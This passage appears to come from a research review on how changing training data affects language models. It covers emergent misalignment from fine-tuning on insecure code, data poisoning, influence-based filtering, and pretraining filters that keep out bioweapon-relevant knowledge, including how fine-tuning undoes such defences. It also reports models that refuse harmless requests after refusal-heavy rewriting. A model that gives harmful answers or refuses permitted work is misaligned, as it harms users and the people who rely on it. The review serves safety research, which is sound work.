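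They conclude that facts carry over from English to Persian only to a limited extent. The 6.4-point gap between the model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects and the English model is small, given that a test of 500 facts has a sampling error of about ±4 points and they trained one model per condition. Splitting the facts by whether the model answered them correctly in English gives better evidence. After the deletion, the Persian-trained model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it answered correctly in English and 24.4% of the others, compared with 27.5% and 24.1% for the English model.

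### What a surviving fact or rule can mean

**The filter missed some evidence.** A rule that deletes sentences containing both "Einstein" and "Princeton" leaves "Einstein fell ill in April. He died in Princeton." Oji and colleagues found a sign that their model had learned facts from this kind of remaining text. When they deleted only sentences containing both halves of a fact, the model was right in Persian on 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, so it probably had not transferred those facts from English. Deleting every mention of the subject lowered this share to 24.4%, about the same as for the English model.

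Misra and Mahowald tested whether missed examples could explain their result. Their filter found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, which suggests that it missed about 140 in the whole corpus, though a sample this small can't rule out several hundred. To see whether models could learn a construction from 300 stray examples, they replaced 300 of the examples they had found with versions in an impossible word order. The models' scores hardly changed. Other researchers could likewise estimate how many examples their filter misses, then measure what models learn from that many.

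Deleting text can have little effect when the remaining text provides similar evidence. Misra and Mahowald found that deleting phrases such as "a few days" had a much smaller effect when the corpus still contained "a beautiful five days". Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that phrases like "a few days" contribute little. As with copies of the same news report, researchers have to delete both sources to see that either mattered.

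**The model guesses well.** A Persian name makes an Iranian city a good guess for a birthplace, even if the model has learned nothing about the person. Oji and colleagues' close alternatives make such guesses less useful. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest correctly at rate g, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With five options, blind guessing gives g = 20%. After all sentences naming the subject were deleted, accuracy was 32.4%, which would mean that the model knew 15.5% of the facts. Using the English model's 26.0% as the guessing rate lowers that estimate to 8.6%. The same calculation for the full corpus gives about 28%. These figures are rough, since a model that has learned Persian can probably guess better than one that hasn't, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of baseline.

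The model may have started learning the facts before the training data was changed. The starting checkpoints in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments still gave wrong answers to the targeted questions, but a model can rank the right answer highly without choosing it. If earlier documents had raised "Paris" to second place among the possible capitals of France, a little more training on unrelated text could move it to first. Researchers could test this by checking how highly the starting checkpoint ranks the right answers. If most of the facts the model still learned had started in second place, earlier learning is a likely explanation. If they had started near the bottom, the model probably learned them from documents in the new stretch of training that the search had missed.

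A small effect is also hard to interpret if the model had little accuracy to lose. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test of facts, for example, the model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly to begin with. A stronger deletion that is almost certain to work can show whether an experiment is able to detect a loss. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document that mentioned either half of a fact, accuracy fell to the baseline. Their test was therefore sensitive enough to detect a loss, so the accuracy that remained after the narrower deletion needs another explanation.

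## What have data interventions shown about unwanted behaviour?

In the experiments on facts, a partial drop in accuracy was enough to show that the replaced documents had mattered. A developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous advice needs a stronger result, because the behaviour has to become rare even with prompts that nobody tested. The developer also has to check that the model is still useful, since a model can avoid giving dangerous advice by refusing every request.

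Most of these experiments change fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning set may have only a few thousand examples, so researchers can retrain many times or write a new dataset as a control. They can also change the request in an example while keeping the answer, or the reverse. But fine-tuning may only bring out a behaviour the model learned in pretraining, in which case deleting fine-tuning examples may do little.

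### Emergent misalignment and its control datasets

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code and did not warn the user about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

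They also built two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and test again.

| Dataset | User's request | Answer | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

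The secure dataset rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on coding tasks weakens a model's earlier safety training, and the educational dataset rules out the explanation that insecure code causes broad misalignment whatever the user asked for. Deleting random examples could not have tested either explanation, because every example in the insecure dataset combines a coding task, a security flaw and a user who didn't ask for the flaw.

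The educational control is useful only if the models trained on it learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they do so about as often as models trained on the insecure dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose matters because it gives the assistant a reason to write insecure code other than bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational and secure datasets, with seven seeds each. Both groups of models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added wording like that of the educational requests, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure models stayed near zero. The stated purpose had therefore limited the misalignment to certain contexts, and the original questions did not reveal it. The effect was small in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

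However, the secure models had never trained on requests with that wording. A closer control would train models on secure code with similar educational requests, to test whether the insecure answers or the unusual wording caused the effect.

### How well the result replicates

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. They used 240 prompts, partly because the best-known result came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

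Emergent misalignment replicated in GPT-4o, where insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on the new prompts. Among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed a significant effect with both of the seeds tested. Three more showed one only with the second seed, so a study that used a single seed would have found emergent misalignment in either two or five of the 12 models, depending on the seed.

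Misalignment usually appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure models did not differ significantly. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task. This suggests that developers could often avoid misalignment by stopping training early, although a real difference may not be statistically significant.

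The results were different for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models significantly more misaligned. The effect also appeared much earlier, on average about 39% of the way through training. Some of the test prompts concern safety and harm, so this training data was closer to the test than insecure code was.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the data

Real fine-tuning sets mix good and bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture with three seeds. On ordinary questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, 25.0% of answers were misaligned for that mixture, and 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

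Cutting the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% made little difference on either test. A researcher who used only the ordinary questions would have concluded that there was no misalignment to remove. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data, which is further evidence that an example's effect on a model depends on the rest of the dataset.

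### Scoring data against a concept

Researchers could look for the training examples behind a bad behaviour by calculating each example's influence on one harmful answer, but the ranking may favour examples that share the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

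Concept Influence scores examples against a direction v in the model's internal state that is associated with a trait, such as "evil". The measured behaviour is

f_v(x) = ⟨v, a(x)⟩

where a(x) is the internal state at one layer when the model processes a test text x. The dot product is large when the state points strongly in the direction of the trait. Kowal and colleagues put this f into the usual influence formula, so the score estimates how training on an example would change the activity of the concept.

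They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. For a training request x with answer y, the scores are:

- **Projection difference:** vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y′ is the model's own answer to the request. This measures how much more strongly the training answer expresses the trait than what the model would have written anyway.
- **Vector filter:** vᵀa(x, y), which leaves out the comparison.

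Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time needed to approximate the curvature. Kowal and colleagues derive the two faster methods from Concept Influence by replacing both the curvature and the relation between training and test gradients with identity matrices. These simplifications are drastic, so the faster methods need their own retraining tests.

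For those tests, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed different shares from the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the models, and had another language model rate their answers for evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

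Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for evil answers from Qwen. The shortcuts were competitive when the training data resembled the test, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics data. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets.

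Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. A method that only separated bad examples from harmless ones might produce the same increase, since the selected set would contain little harmless data. A comparison with training on an equally large random sample of the bad examples would show whether the worst ones are also ranked highest.

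Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. They describe no comparison with a random 5%, which might also have taught the model to follow instructions while exposing it to fewer toxic examples than the full dataset did.

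### When targeted removal does no better than random removal

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) shows how much comparison with a random control matters. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on this mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then removed half of the examples, chosen by different methods, and retrained.

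| How the 6,000 removed examples were chosen | Financial examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal states | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier of internal states) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Random removal left the proportions of the mixture almost unchanged but lowered misalignment by nearly 5 points, so most of the drop with EK-FAC may not have come from its ranking. The method based on changes in internal states removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC, yet the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers. The method may have found the more harmful financial examples, or the difference may be noise between training runs.

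Rosser and Lee then tried to remove seven behaviours that a model picked up from an ordinary fine-tuning set of 25,000 examples. The behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples generally did no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the main exception.

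Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned to act as a typical chatbot, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data makes it do so. Refusal did not increase after training on code alone, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples ranked most relevant to refusal, which is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

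### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Selected examples may still be useful for changing behaviour even when deleting them gives poor results. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues tested this by making different changes to the same examples. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

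For each model, the interventions targeted the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the lowest. Each set was deleted, doubled in weight, or given abstentions in place of its answers. Random sets of equal size received the same changes, and the order of the data was kept fixed.

Deleting or upweighting training data had weak, unstable effects on abstention, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the data was far more reliable. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

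| Model | Unchanged | Random set rewritten | Highest-influence set rewritten | Lowest-influence set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples selected by influence beat rewriting random ones by 2 to 16 percentage points. In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-influence set worked better than rewriting the high-influence set. Many examples in the lowest-influence set originally gave a confident answer where an abstention was appropriate, so rewriting them reverses what the model learns from them. High-influence examples often contain an abstention already, which leaves less to change.

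Rewriting the highest-influence examples often caused a large early rise in abstention that faded later in training, whereas the effect of rewriting the lowest-influence examples tended to grow more slowly but keep growing. A test at an early checkpoint could therefore have favoured the wrong set. Rewriting more examples (800, 1,600, then 3,200) generally increased the effect, but deleting or upweighting more examples did not consistently do so.

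Gradient size may explain this. If the model already predicts an example's original answer well, the gradient is small, so deleting the example or doubling its weight changes little. An unexpected abstention has a high loss, so its gradient is likely to be large.

Rewriting the lowest-influence set made OLMo 2 7B abstain more often, but the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70% because gains on unanswerable questions offset the losses from needless abstentions.

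Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the model's safety score on one set of harmful prompts. The unchanged model scored 79.2.

| Change | Highest-influence set | Lowest-influence set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Given double weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
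| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

If the influence scores were accurate, deleting the highest-influence examples should have weakened refusal and deleting the lowest-influence examples should have strengthened it. But each deletion lowered the refusal score by 0.8 points, less than random deletion did. Choosing examples by influence clearly helped when their answers were replaced with ones that encouraged refusal. When the new answers discouraged refusal, putting them in random examples lowered refusal on these prompts almost as much as putting them in the highest-influence examples, so the new answers mattered more than which examples contained them.

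Encouraging refusal also made the model turn down more harmless requests. Its score on a test that penalises needless refusals fell from 51.6 to 25.2 after the researchers rewrote the highest-influence set, but only to 50.4 after they rewrote random examples. The safer scores on harmful prompts are therefore partly due to the model refusing more requests in general.

### Filtering a capability out of pretraining

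If a behaviour depends on specific knowledge, developers can try to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material.

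| Model | Documents removed from the first stage | Documents removed from the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |

The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The weak filter sent these flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier judged relevant to the risk. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data repeated a little text to make up the difference. For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text similar.

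O'Brien and colleagues also had to guard against shortcuts in one of their tests, a public multiple-choice exam on related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

On this second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers did not train a comparison model with an equal amount of random text removed, but general damage is an unlikely explanation because they saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. They also had no comparison model with an equal amount of other biology text removed, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect came from removing the most dangerous material.

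A low score could also mean that the knowledge is present but suppressed. To check, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. If the filtered models had only suppressed the knowledge, fine-tuning would probably have restored it, so this is good evidence that they had never learned much of it.

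The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, calls this resistance to tampering rather than robustness, because enough good data would presumably teach the model what the filter had removed.

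The filter removed knowledge, but the filtered models still performed well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further fine-tuning and a passage with the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the same topics. This didn't suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents, though false, helped the models guess by familiarising them with biological concepts.
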